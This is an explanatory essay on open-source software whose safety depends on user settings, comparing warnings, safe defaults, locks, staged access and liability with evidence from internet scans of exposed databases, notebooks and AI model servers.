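# Open-source tools whose safety depends on user settings: warnings, defaults, locks and liability

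## What it means to leave safety to the user's settings

The makers of many powerful open-source tools release them with protections that are switched off, optional or easy to remove, and expect whoever installs the tool to choose safe settings. A database may let in anyone who connects until its owner sets a password. A line in a settings file can determine whether a 3D printer's software cuts the power to an overheating part.

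The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), the usual standard for open source, lists ten criteria for a program's licence. Making the source code, the text programmers write, public is not enough. The licence must also let anybody change the program and pass it on, and it may not exclude any person, group or field of use. An author who wanted to keep careless people or arms dealers from using a program therefore could not write that ban into the licence and still call the program open source.

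*The MIT License*, a typical open-source licence, has three short paragraphs in the Open Source Initiative's copy. The first lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software, and the second requires only that the notice stay attached. The third, in capitals, offers the software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and disclaims the authors' liability for any damage. Anyone who uses the software under this licence therefore also accepts the risk.

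### From maintainer to third party

Several people usually stand between the author of a tool and the person it may hurt. A *maintainer* is the person or group that writes and releases the original. A *repackager* passes it on in another form, for example by building it into a hardware device, writing a tutorial, or preparing a ready-made image for rented cloud servers. The *operator* installs and runs it. A *third party* neither releases nor runs the tool but may be harmed by it, as a clinic's patients are when the clinic's database leaks.

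A tool's maintainer, repackager and operator can each choose its settings. The maintainer first sets the *default*, the setting a tool has if nobody changes it, but developers who reuse the code copy the default too, and repackagers edit it. Valkey's developers built their database from the code of an older one, Redis, and Valkey's *Documentation* describes a protective mode in almost the same words as the Redis manual. AlmaLinux, which distributes a free operating system, supplies its own settings file for a component of the database MongoDB, and that file restricts the component to connections from the same machine. An operator who copies commands from a tutorial may start with much less restrictive settings, without knowing that anybody chose them.

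### Bugs, configuration hazards and hazardous purposes

A *configuration hazard* is a danger that depends on a setting the user controls, not on a programming error. In *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Scarfone and Mell (2010) similarly divided the weaknesses of computer systems into software flaws, which are unintended errors in design or code; security configuration issues, where the chosen settings weaken the software; and feature misuse, where someone abuses the trust that a useful feature relies on. For example, someone can misuse a mail program's ability to display formatted messages by sending a disguised link.

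A patch can remove a bug but not a configuration hazard. In December 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in *Vulnerability affecting MongoDB* of a flaw that let a remote attacker read parts of a MongoDB server's memory without logging in. Operators could remove the flaw by installing one of the fixed versions MongoDB issued. In *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) studied administrative web pages that require no login and will run commands for anyone who reaches them. This configuration hazard, they write, is "based on a feature and not a bug", and keeping the software up to date does not prevent it. Of the 25 popular open-source applications they examined, nine were insecure as installed.

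It can be hard to distinguish a bug from an unsafe setting. According to Censys' *December 27 Advisory*, the MongoDB flaw affected only servers that used zlib compression, which is on by default, so an operator could also have avoided the bug by changing a setting. It is still a bug because the corrected version removed the danger without any change to the settings.

Some tools are meant to do something dangerous. A design file for a working gun does what its author intended when the gun fires, so there is nothing to patch, and no setting can remove the danger without removing what people downloaded the file for. This *hazardous purpose* goes further than what Scarfone and Mell call feature misuse, where harm comes only after someone breaks the designer's assumptions. Their distinction between a setting and a feature is still useful. A switch that disables phishing warnings in a mail program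 changes only its security, whereas one that disables all formatted mail also removes a function. Many real settings fall somewhere between the two.

Scarfone and Mell think insecure settings are unavoidable because the most secure choice often makes the software useless, and many settings improve security in one way while weakening it in another. For example, locking an account after one wrong password leaves an attacker almost no chance of guessing the password, but it also locks out an owner who makes a typing error, and an attacker can lock out everybody by entering one wrong password per account.

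Configuration hazards seem to be getting more common. The security non-profit OWASP ranked security misconfiguration second in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), up from fifth in 2021. Three per cent of the applications tested had at least one such weakness, and OWASP attributes the rise to software engineers leaving more of an application's behaviour to configuration. These figures measure *exposure*, meaning tools left open to attack or accident, not *harm*, meaning losses that somebody suffered.

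### One database, two settings

Suppose a small shop rents a server and keeps its customers' orders there in MongoDB. (Current versions of MongoDB no longer have an approved open-source licence, as Coopersmith (2025) points out in *"MongoBleed" CVE-2025-14847 in many versions of MongoDB*.) Two settings largely determine who can get at the orders. One controls which of the server's own network addresses the database listens on. If it listens only on "localhost", only programs on the same machine can connect, but the server's public address allows connections from anywhere. The other determines whether the database checks who is connecting and what they may do. MongoDB describes the result of leaving this check disabled: "A user can access any database and perform any action."

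With no firewall in front of the server, the two settings give four combinations.

| Where the database listens | Login required? | Who can reach the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine only | No | Any person or program already on the server, including an intruder who came in through the shop's website |
| Same machine only | Yes | People and programs on the server that also have a valid login |
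| Public address | Yes | Anyone on the internet can connect, but only someone with a valid login should get data |
| Public address | No | Anyone on the internet, who can read, change or delete everything |

MongoDB now ships in the state shown in the top row, though it did not always. Its address setting is a *safe default*, meaning the protection is on until the user removes it. Its login is an *opt-in protection*, meaning it stays off until the user turns it on. With this combination, a single edit can move the shop to the bottom row. Suppose the owner moves the website to a second server, and the site can no longer reach the database. The owner opens up the address setting, the site works again, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. In 2015, the developer of Redis, who blogs as antirez, described the same habit among Redis users: when the local-only line in the settings file blocks their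 connections, most of those who know little about security just delete the line and restart.

MongoDB's manual warns operators to secure the database before opening it to a public address, and its example of how to limit access shows the address and login settings side by side. But the settings are separate, so opening the database to a public address does not turn on the login.

In both of the public combinations, the shop's database is an *exposed instance*, a running copy of a program that anyone can reach from the public internet. A scan that counts exposed instances will therefore include databases with sound passwords unless the researchers also test the login. A password also protects less than the table suggests, because attackers could exploit the December 2025 flaw without logging in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators who could not patch immediately to restrict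 network access to trusted addresses.

Security engineers would say that the two settings move the *trust boundary*, the line inside which a program treats every input or user as friendly. That line encloses the server in the top row of the table and the whole internet in the bottom row. The Redis project tells users that the database is for trusted clients in trusted environments, which leaves the operator to build the boundary. The blunter version from antirez is "please protect it from the outside world yourself".

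### Five instruments

Makers, courts and lawmakers have five main ways to address a hazard that depends on a tool's settings. These differ in who has to act, when, and what burden they place on the user.

A *warning* requires the least work from the maintainer, who writes it once and shows it at download, installation or start-up. The operator then has to read the warning, believe it and know what to do about it. One of the bluntest warnings Karl and colleagues found was for Nomad, a program for managing groups of servers: "Nomad is not secure-by-default".

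A safe default requires the maintainer to do the work before release, and it protects operators who do nothing. People who need the open setting must take an extra step. In *SoK*, a review of 148 papers on safe and secure defaults, Ruohonen (2024) traces the idea to a 1975 article by Saltzer and Schroeder, who held that a system should refuse access unless a specific condition permits it. Redis added such a default in version 3.2. If the database listens on every address and has no password, it answers only programs on the same machine and sends all others an error message explaining the problem.

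The effect of a safe default depends on how many users keep it. Researchers have suggested that users may keep defaults because they lack the skill to change them, fear breaking something, or take them as a hint about what is reasonable. Ruohonen found that most such claims lack robust evidence, and one study in the review found that owners of wireless networks frequently change their default configurations.

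A *lock* is a protection that the user is not meant to be able to remove. The Redis protection is not a lock, because an administrator can switch it off. The maker installs a lock before release, and users lose any legitimate uses that it also blocks. Ruohonen gives an example from healthcare, where staff must sometimes get around access controls to save a patient's life. Locks are harder to enforce in open-source tools, because a licence that lets anybody change the code also lets them delete the lock. Locks that hold tend to depend on something outside the code, such as a chip that runs only software signed by the manufacturer.

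Under *staged access*, features unlock one by one as the user completes tests or tasks. The maintainer designs the sequence in advance, and the user works through it after installation. This takes time, and it may take an expert as long as a beginner.

*Liability*, the legal duty to pay for a loss, applies after the damage, when a court decides who owes what, though the prospect of a lawsuit may change what a maker ships in the first place. It can affect users indirectly, if makers raise prices or withdraw features, and users can have to pay directly, if the court finds the person who changed the setting at fault. The MIT License includes a disclaimer meant to protect the maintainer from liability, but it does not settle every claim, because a third party never accepted the licence.

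### Who gets hurt

A stranger who deletes the shop's orders harms the operator, but one who copies the customers' addresses harms third parties who had no say in the settings. The victims may also have no connection with the shop. Karl and colleagues found 4,221 open installations on the internet, which they estimated was enough for a small botnet, a group of hijacked machines that an attacker can turn on other targets. The Mirai botnet, discovered in 2016, consisted of compromised internet-connected devices. Ruohonen notes that such devices often ship with default or weak passwords.

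Then there is the third party whom the operator means to hurt, such as the person at whom someone points a printed gun.

A setting can prevent a mistake because the operator, on reflection, would want the protection. A shop owner, for example, does not want a database that is open to the world. A password can also keep out a thief who acts on purpose, because the thief does not control the shop's settings. But when the operator intends the harm, the attacker does control the settings. That person can change a safe default in a minute and may already know the danger a warning describes. A lock or a tedious series of tests might still deter somebody acting on impulse, but settings protect the victim only as long as the attacker cannot or will not remove them.

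The tools that best illustrate these instruments put different people at risk. Server software, including MongoDB and Redis, has a long record of changed defaults, and its failures harm operators and their customers. Firmware for 3D printers, the software built into the machine, can include or omit a check against overheating, which matters most to the household where the printer stands. Drone software lets pilots set limits on their own flights, and DJI, a large drone maker, has removed a lock that kept its aircraft out of restricted areas. With router firmware, the question is whether to lock radio settings, since a badly set transmitter can disturb other people's equipment. Home-built systems for dosing insulin, which put the user's own body at risk, use staged access. Files for 3D-printed firearms have the most plainly hazardous purpose of these tools. Operators of self-hosted AI agents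 such as OpenClaw, which use a language model to carry out tasks on their owner's computer, face the same questions about addresses and passwords as the shop, and must also decide how much the agent may do without asking.

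## Arguments for and against leaving safety to users

Maintainers who leave safety to users usually have reasons. ArduPilot's *Security*, the security guide for an open-source drone autopilot, explains that the software trusts all its inputs by default and that users are responsible for securing the radio link that controls the aircraft. According to the guide, the autopilot often runs on limited hardware and cannot make every check itself, so the system as a whole has to be secure. The developers also want to balance security against ease of use and the user's rights under the licence.

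The four main arguments for leaving safety to users are that maintainers know too little about each user's situation, that users can remove any protection anyway, that volunteers lack the resources for the work, and that operators are best placed to prevent harm.

### Maintainers cannot foresee every use

A database without a password is dangerous on a public server but fairly harmless on a laptop that never goes online. If the right setting depends on where the program runs, and the operator knows this but the maintainer doesn't, it seems to follow that the operator should choose. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* describes configuration as a way of asking users questions and discusses two approaches, one of which is to offer as many settings as possible. Some of the researchers in Ruohonen's review doubt that anyone can design "a secure default that can anticipate every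 possible use".

Maintainers do often guess when they set defaults. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) examined how developers chose new default values for 32 numerical settings. The developers mentioned systematic performance testing for only nine. They had adjusted ten others after failures in live systems, and the researchers found no explanation for the remaining 13. But the best value for such a setting can depend on the workload, whereas the need for a password does not.

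The main objection to leaving safety to users is that maintainers have to choose a default anyway. A maintainer who releases a database without a password knows no more about the user's machine than one who requires a password, so ignorance is no reason to prefer the open setting. If anything, it favours the setting whose failure is easier to notice. An operator who cannot get into a database finds out immediately, while one whose database is open may notice nothing until the data is gone.

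Maintainers can reply that they don't have to choose. *Influencing Software Usage*, a 1998 paper, lists three options for a feature that needs configuring: set a default, leave the feature off, or make users configure it before they can use it. In Ayende's *Database security and defaults*, a developer of the database RavenDB describes something close to the third. A production copy of RavenDB refuses to start without a login requirement unless the operator has explicitly allowed this. The person who knows the network still decides, but can no longer leave the database open by accident. Maintainers who make this reply concede a good deal, though, since a server that will not start is about as safe a default as there is. The operator's knowledge of the network is a reason to ask the operator, but it doesn't justify running unprotected until the operator answers.

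Leaving safety to users also assumes that operators make good use of what they know. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) graded the encryption settings of websites. The default settings of the popular web servers Apache and Nginx had improved, and the newest versions earned a B. Many sites with custom settings still got a B, C or F, and the researchers could not explain why operators changed settings without making their sites more secure.

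### Anyone can remove the protection

A built-in protection in an open-source tool still covers everyone who leaves it in place, and how many people do so depends on how users behave. Some people conclude that such a protection protects nobody and only gets in the way of honest users, because anyone may edit the code, but being able to remove a protection does not mean that everyone will.

The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people are donors unless they opt out with countries where they have to opt in. About 98% of people counted as consenting in the seven opt-out countries, compared with about 15% in the four opt-in countries (as summarised in Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024, *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*). Countries differ in many other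 ways, but Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which people could change the default answer with one click. When donation was the default, 82% agreed to be donors, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. The effect was significant in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, significant in the opposite direction in two, and not significant in ten. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The researchers did not find that defaults worked better when they saved more effort, but few of the studies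 had varied the effort.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust this kind of research. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a collection of studies on nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category closest to defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was too weak to say whether there was any average effect. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide many real effects, and that this average depends on assuming that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. On Maier and colleagues' own model, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an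 average effect of 0.26. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias in their narrower set of studies and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. It seems safe to say that defaults often matter, but not to use the 27-point figure to predict their effect on passwords.

An organ donation default also differs from a database default because it never stops anybody from doing their job. Most people can ignore their donor status for life, but an operator whose website cannot reach its database has to change something right away. Ayende complains that users fight the measures meant to protect them. If a protection blocks ordinary work, more users will probably turn it off than the donation studies suggest.

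People can also keep a default without it achieving its purpose. Dallacker and colleagues followed five countries that switched to an opt-out system for organ donation and found no increase in deceased donors. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults*, an analysis of switches between 2000 and 2023, found only a small rise that was not statistically significant. Relatives can still object, and hospitals still need surgeons. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) is more favourable to opt-out systems but calls presumed consent one factor among many. Similarly, operators who leave a tool's default login page on may still choose weak passwords.

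*Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015) examined the settings of thousands of customers of a commercial storage system, along with hundreds of configuration files for Apache and the database MySQL. Depending on the system, only 6.1% to 16.7% of the available settings had been set by most users. The users were mainly professional administrators. In an informal survey of ordinary computer users, described in UIE's *Do users change their settings?* (2011), fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150 or more settings in Microsoft Word, even though automatic saving was off by default.

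Most settings never need changing, so low rates like these don't prove that people keep unsuitable ones. Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence in a study of 620 configuration problems. Depending on the software, between 17.5% and 53.3% of the problems arose because users had kept a default that was wrong for their system.

Defenders of the freedom argument can still reply that a default stops only careless users. This is true, and it matters a great deal when the operator intends harm. They can also reply that people have a right to control their own machines, whether or not a protection would work. This is an objection to locks, since an owner can switch off a safe default and so keeps that right. Publishers of gun files also appeal to free speech.

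### Volunteers cannot carry the burden

Many maintainers are unpaid, and safety work takes time. If users could demand that work as a duty, some maintainers would stop publishing, and everyone would lose their tools. Semgrep, a security company, says in its blog post *Open Source Security* that when an open-source project is in trouble, the scarcest resource is people with time and context. It adds that money helps but doesn't give anyone more hours in the day.

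Changing a default can mean editing one line, but the edit is rarely the hard part. Other people's systems may depend on the old behaviour, and the cloud developers in *An Evolutionary Study* often considered a new default inappropriate if it would radically change how the system behaved. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #52* describes one way to limit the disruption. When engineers changed the default behaviour of a memory allocator, the component that hands out a computer's memory to programs, they kept a switch that restored the old behaviour. They had tested the change more thoroughly than most volunteers could, but a few applications still ran into trouble. Those applications could opt out while the rest kept the improvement.

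Even a one-line change can generate many requests for help. If one in a hundred of a tool's 100,000 operators writes in, and each message takes 15 minutes to answer, the maintainer spends 250 hours replying. But leaving everything to users generates requests too. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 17.3% to 48.5% of configuration issues came from users who had trouble finding or setting the right parameter.

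Choosing the safe setting in a first release breaks nothing, because nobody relies on the open one yet, but switching to it ten years later may break thousands of systems. Someone other than the volunteer maintainer can also make the change. Nginx by default lets the visitor's browser decide which encryption method takes priority, but the makers of Ubuntu changed this in the version they distribute, so that the server decides. The argument that maintainers lack the resources to make defaults safe is therefore much weaker for a well-funded organization that repackages the software.

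### The cheapest cost avoider

The remaining argument is that operators should be responsible because they chose the tool, benefit from it, control the machine and can prevent the harm by changing a setting. Even if all of this is true, operators may not be the people best placed to prevent the harm.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should, apart from doing justice, minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them and of running the legal system (Schäfer and Schönenberger 1998, in the *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*). On this view, the burden should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff later used the idea in a test for strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. Under a related formula from the American judge Learned Hand, someone is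 negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss, or *B* < *PL*.

A post on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, applies Calabresi's idea to defective code and suggests that software writers are the least-cost avoiders because users don't and can't take adequate precautions. This argument is more plausible for bugs than for configuration hazards, which users can avoid by changing their settings.

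Suppose 100,000 people install a database that starts without a password. Turning the password on or off takes each operator three minutes, and changing the default would take the maintainer an hour. One operator in a hundred needs the open setting, perhaps because a firewall already protects the machine. Under the open default, the other 99,000 operators spend a total of 4,950 hours turning the password on. Under the safe default, the total is 51 hours, including the maintainer's. The maintainer could still prevent the harm with less effort than the users if that one hour were worth a thousand of anyone else's.

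These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the answer.

| Assumptions | Hours lost, open default | Hours lost, safe default | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 operators; 1% need the open setting and take 3 minutes to restore it | 4,950 | 51 | Safe |
| 10 operators, none of whom needs the open setting | 0.5 | 1 | Open |
| 100,000 operators; the change breaks the systems of 1%, who take 2 hours each to repair them | 4,950 | 2,001 | Safe |
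| The same, but the change breaks the systems of 5% | 4,750 | 10,001 | Open |
| Also, 40% of the other operators never turn the password on, and 1 in 100 of these suffers a loss worth 100 hours | 40,850 | 10,001 | Safe |
| The same, but only 1 in 1,000 suffers the loss | 6,650 | 10,001 | Open |

With so many operators, the maintainer's hour hardly affects the result, which depends mainly on how many systems the change breaks. If everyone who needs the password turns it on, and each repair takes two hours, the change takes more time than it saves once more than about 2.4% of operators depend on the open setting.

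But not everyone will turn the setting on, and three minutes is a low estimate for someone who first has to learn that it exists. One version of MySQL had 461 settings. Once some operators do nothing, the result depends mostly on how often an unprotected database leads to a loss, which a count of exposed databases doesn't measure. If 5% of systems break and 40% of the remaining operators do nothing, the break-even point is about one loss per 530 unprotected databases.

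For some decisions, the operator can prevent harm more easily than anyone else, whatever the default settings are. A maintainer can require a login, but cannot know which of a clinic's employees should see which records.

Defenders of volunteers can also accept the calculation as a good reason to ask a maintainer for a safe default, but a weaker reason to make the maintainer pay when there isn't one. The maintainer in the first row saves other people nearly 4,900 hours and receives nothing for it. A company facing liability can raise its prices, whereas someone who gives software away can only absorb the cost or stop. Even companies sometimes stop, and Schäfer and Schönenberger report that many manufacturers facing very high liability insurance premiums left the market.

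### People who never agreed

The licence divides the risk between maintainer and operator, but the patients whose records are in a clinic's database did not agree to it. Lawfare's *Bad Code* describes how the harms of software spread from its users to third parties, and then to everyone on an increasingly connected and insecure network. Sharma's *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (2023) includes costs to the public in its list of open source's market failures.

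This undermines the argument from responsibility even if operators are careful about their own interests. An operator who weighs three minutes' work against only their own expected loss, and not their customers', will take too little care. In the last row of the table, 38 operators suffer a loss. If each incident also takes 1,000 hours in total from customers, the total for the open default rises from 6,650 hours to 44,650, and the total for the safe default is again much lower.

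The usual reply is that the clinic took the patients' data and so owes them protection, whatever software it chose. Holding the operator responsible works when the victims can identify the operator and the operator can pay, but it works badly for someone whose website is knocked offline by traffic from thousands of hijacked machines, each belonging to a different stranger. A patient could also reasonably refuse to bear a risk for the clinic's convenience, even if that arrangement wasted the fewest hours overall.

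### Which premises are empirical

Researchers could test much of this by finding out how many operators keep a protection that gets in their way, whether operators choose better settings than maintainers do, how much work a changed default causes, and how often an open installation leads to a loss. For server software, the internet scan by Karl and colleagues gives some evidence of how many operators leave a default in place, but it measures exposure, not losses. There is less evidence about maintainers. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) describes their views on handling security flaws as understudied.

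One premise, that anyone may delete a protection from open-source code, follows from the licence and needs no survey evidence. Other premises are moral: that a volunteer owes strangers nothing beyond the code, that installing a program means accepting its risks, and that a lower total cost can justify endangering a third party.

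## Warnings compared with safe defaults in server software

Karl and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether warnings work as well as safe defaults. They studied how people had set up the programs they put on the internet, starting with the five most popular open-source programs in each of five categories: systems that build and test software automatically, website managers, server cluster managers, notebooks for writing and running code, and control panels. They excluded seven programs, mostly because these gave strangers no way to run code. Of the other 18, nine gave strangers access by default, four had done so in older versions, and five were safe by default but easy to open to strangers by mistake.

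On 3 June 2021, the researchers scanned about 3.5 billion IPv4 addresses. Their scanner checked which addresses answered, whether the answer came from one of the 18 programs, and whether a stranger could open a page meant only for the administrator. It did not guess passwords or run commands, so a server with the password "admin" counted as protected.

The scan found about 2.5 million hosts (machines reachable at an address) running one of the programs, and 4,221 of them needed no login. The overall rate is low largely because more than half of the hosts ran WordPress, which can be accessed without a login only until somebody finishes installing it, so the rates for individual programs are more informative.

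| Default | Program | Exposed hosts | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, no warning | Docker (runs programs in self-contained packages) | 893 | 73.6% |
| Unsafe, no warning | Hadoop (processes large data sets) | 923 | 60.2% |
| Unsafe, no warning | Zeppelin (notebook) | 1,033 | 7.9% |
| Unsafe, with a warning | Nomad (cluster manager) | 1,231 | 59.2% |
| Unsafe, with a warning | GoCD (builds and tests software) | 587 | 6.1% |
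| Unsafe, with a warning | Polynote (notebook) | 8 | All 8 |
| Safe | Kubernetes (cluster manager) | 706,235 | 0.1% |
| Safe | Consul (helps programs on a network find each other) | 9,447 | 2.0% |
| Safe | JupyterLab (notebook) | 1,369 | 3.9% |
| Changed from unsafe to safe | Jupyter Notebook | 9,549 | 3.3% |
| Changed from unsafe to safe | Jenkins (builds and tests software) | 2,440 | 3.3% |

Across the three programs without a warning, 45% of hosts were open, compared with 42% across the three with a warning. Programs with safe defaults were open much less often. The contrast is clearest among cluster management tools, where Docker, Hadoop and Nomad were open on 59% to 74% of hosts, and Kubernetes and Consul on 2% or fewer. The gap is smaller among notebooks, where Zeppelin's rate is about twice JupyterLab's.

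Karl and colleagues found that more than nine in ten exposed copies of Zeppelin and GoCD had a login, although neither program has one by default. These figures fit poorly with their conclusion that users rarely change defaults, even for critical security settings.

### What the scan could not see

People who heed a warning and keep a program off the internet don't appear in the table. Suppose 10,000 people install a notebook, a warning persuades 9,900 of them to keep it private, and the other 100 ignore it. A scan would find 100 hosts, all open, and the warning would look useless. Polynote's eight open hosts could reflect a warning that failed or one that worked very well. Karl and colleagues call their data on warnings inconclusive for this reason.

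The programs also attract different users. Professional teams probably run Kubernetes more often than notebooks, and they might have set a password whatever the default was. "Safe" also means different things for different programs. Consul's interface is reachable by default, but the researchers counted a copy as open only if somebody had turned on a feature that runs commands. Docker's rate is probably too high, because the scan covered the port (a numbered channel for connections) that Docker conventionally uses for unprotected traffic but not the one for protected traffic.

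Operators could easily miss any of the three warnings, because Nomad's and GoCD's were in the documentation and Polynote's was on its download page. GoCD's manual calls the lack of a login "great for a trial" before telling operators to change it. None of the warnings interrupted the installation, though one that did might work better.

The comparison gives good reason to think that safe defaults leave fewer exposed servers open, but very little reason to think that a warning in a manual does the same. It doesn't show how much of the difference the defaults caused. Safe defaults also don't prevent every open server. Only 0.1% of exposed Kubernetes servers were open, but that was still 495 servers, about four times as many as for Zeppelin, GoCD and Polynote combined.

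### Jupyter's new password

Comparing one program before and after its default changes is fairer than comparing different programs, because the program's purpose stays the same. Jupyter Notebook, which lets people write and run code in a web browser, started without a login until December 2016, when version 4.3 began generating a random password during installation.

Some people suddenly could not open notebooks they had used for years. A question about the problem on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had more than 80,000 views. The accepted answer explained how to remove the password completely, with a warning that this was "very unsafe". Programmers disable other protections too. Ruohonen describes research in which developers disabled security measures that a tool imposed on them, which introduced new vulnerabilities.

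Karl and colleagues say that the change was effective but slow, though they give two accounts of the remaining insecure notebooks that are hard to reconcile. In their results, they write that most of these notebooks were running releases from slightly after the change, which suggests that their owners had removed the password. In their discussion, they attribute 80% of the insecure notebooks to very old versions, which made up less than 5% of all copies.

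If the second account is right, the effect was large. Eighty per cent of the 313 open notebooks is about 250, and 5% of all 9,549 copies is about 477, so more than half of the very old copies were open, compared with at most 0.7% of the rest. Part of that gap may reflect differences between owners, since someone who has not updated a program for five years has probably neglected other things. If the first account is right, many of the remaining open notebooks belonged to people who had rejected the new default, and waiting for old versions to disappear would not have closed them.

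Hadoop kept its unsafe default of requiring no login. Installations without a login were spread fairly evenly across old and new releases, so people were still setting up new releases that way.

### Newer scans of AI servers

More recent scans have focused on programs that let people run AI language models on their own machines. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find 320,102 services running 15 such programs and related tools. They sent requests without a login to a sample of each. Ollama, a popular program for running models, answered in 80% of cases, compared with 0.5% for Open WebUI, a web interface that people often install on top of it.

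As in 2021, the rates seem to differ widely between programs that people use together. But a low rate doesn't prove that a login was enabled. Hou and colleagues note that some services may have exposed only the web page and not the functions behind it. A high rate can also mislead. Jupyter Notebook responded in 14% of cases, which seems much worse than the 3.3% in 2021, but the only function that responded gives out system information. None of the 13 functions for controlling notebook sessions responded.

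Repackaging software can undo a safe default, as it did with Ollama. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Ollama has no built-in login, but that a normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine. The official Docker version, started with the standard command, accepts them from anywhere. Tutorials also routinely tell users to change the address setting so that they can reach the model from another device. Anyone who then finds the server can use its computing power and copy or delete its models.

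The researchers scanned for open Ollama servers every day for a year. The daily count rose 53%, from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,059 in February 2026, though it fell by about a third in the middle of the year. Each server counted had answered a stranger's request, so the figure measures exposure better than a count of open ports.

Operators rarely updated the servers they had exposed. For each of five known security flaws, the Ollama researchers identified addresses running a version from before the fix and checked them again at the end of the year. Between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, depending on the flaw. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because a server that changed its address would count as having disappeared.

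Absolute counts from such scans may be unreliable. The search engine that Hou and colleagues used listed 155,423 Ollama services on 20 April 2025. Five days later, the daily scan by Xu and colleagues found 16,821, its highest count of the year. Outdated entries in the search engine could explain some of this ninefold difference, but four fifths of the services that Hou and colleagues sampled responded. Differences between programs measured in the same way are probably more reliable than the totals.

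### From open servers to losses

To find out whether attackers targeted open servers, Karl and colleagues set up 18 decoys, one for each program, and left them open for four weeks from 9 June 2021. They counted an attack only when somebody ran a command on the machine. They recorded 2,195 attacks, which affected only seven of the programs.

Hadoop received 1,921 of these attacks, the first within an hour. The first attack on Docker came after almost seven hours, and the first on Jupyter Notebook after two days. Five attackers carried out about two thirds of the total. On the compromised machines the researchers sampled, most of the intruders were mining cryptocurrency. One intruder repeatedly tried to shut down the JupyterLab server, perhaps to protect its owner.

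Nobody attacked the Nomad decoy, although 59% of the exposed Nomad hosts were open. The share of open servers is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a default causes. The harm also depends on which programs attackers have learned to look for, which can change quickly. The JupyterLab decoy, for example, had few attacks at the start of the four weeks and many more towards the end.

Decoys have no real owner, so these attacks show a risk and not a loss. For databases, there is evidence of losses too. *All your (data)base are belong to us* (2025) examined 60,427 compromised database servers over three years. Attackers had logged in where there was no password or a weak one, deleted the contents and left a note demanding money. The researchers' own decoys fell victim within 14 hours. Paganini (2026), in *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases*, reports on a team that tracked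 65,907 exposed systems over five years and counted 30,515 databases hit by ransom attacks. Neither total separates missing passwords from weak ones, so they can't show how many of these losses a login requirement would have prevented. (MongoDB, one of the databases in the five-year count, had already changed its default address before that count began.)

Many open servers also stay open for weeks. Karl and colleagues checked the 4,221 hosts every three hours for four weeks. About 10% were no longer open after six hours, but the decline then slowed to between 5% and 10% a week, and more than half were still open at the end. Another 1,823 had gone offline or behind a firewall. Only 139, about 3%, were still online and had been fixed. Even that figure may overstate how many owners secured their servers, because in some cases the fix was that someone had finished installing a website manager,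 and that person could have been an attacker who then locked the owner out.

### Why vulnerability databases leave settings out

An operator who doesn't read the manual might learn about an open server from a security scanner, a program that checks a company's machines for known weaknesses. Karl and colleagues ran two leading commercial scanners on their decoys. The first detected five of the 18 open programs and the second detected three. Both found Docker and Consul, but neither raised an alarm about 12 of the programs, including JupyterLab, which attackers were already exploiting. The second scanner took several hours, and intruders broke into some decoys while it was still running.

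The researchers link these gaps to disagreement about whether a missing login is a vulnerability. Some of the programs' websites advertised the lack of a login as a convenience.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main catalogue of vulnerabilities, gives each publicly known flaw a number. Many of the organisations that assign these numbers are software makers cataloguing flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) say that assigning organisations should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly when the behaviour is surprising or lets an attacker in directly. However, they may leave out defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known", and they should generally not count well-documented changes that an authorised user makes.

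The second exception covers the Jupyter users who removed their passwords and the shop owner who opens a database to the internet. It is hard to object to, since a catalogue of products can't list every mistake an operator might make. The first exception is more troublesome because a maintainer who documents an unsafe default thoroughly has a better argument for keeping it out of the catalogue. If warnings in manuals do little to get operators to close their servers, the catalogue may omit hazards that operators still need to hear about. There is a case for the exception, though, since a default that everyone knows about surprises nobody and people disagree about what counts as insecure. Maintainers can also set their own limits, as the AI agent project OpenClaw does with a list of security reports that it closes.

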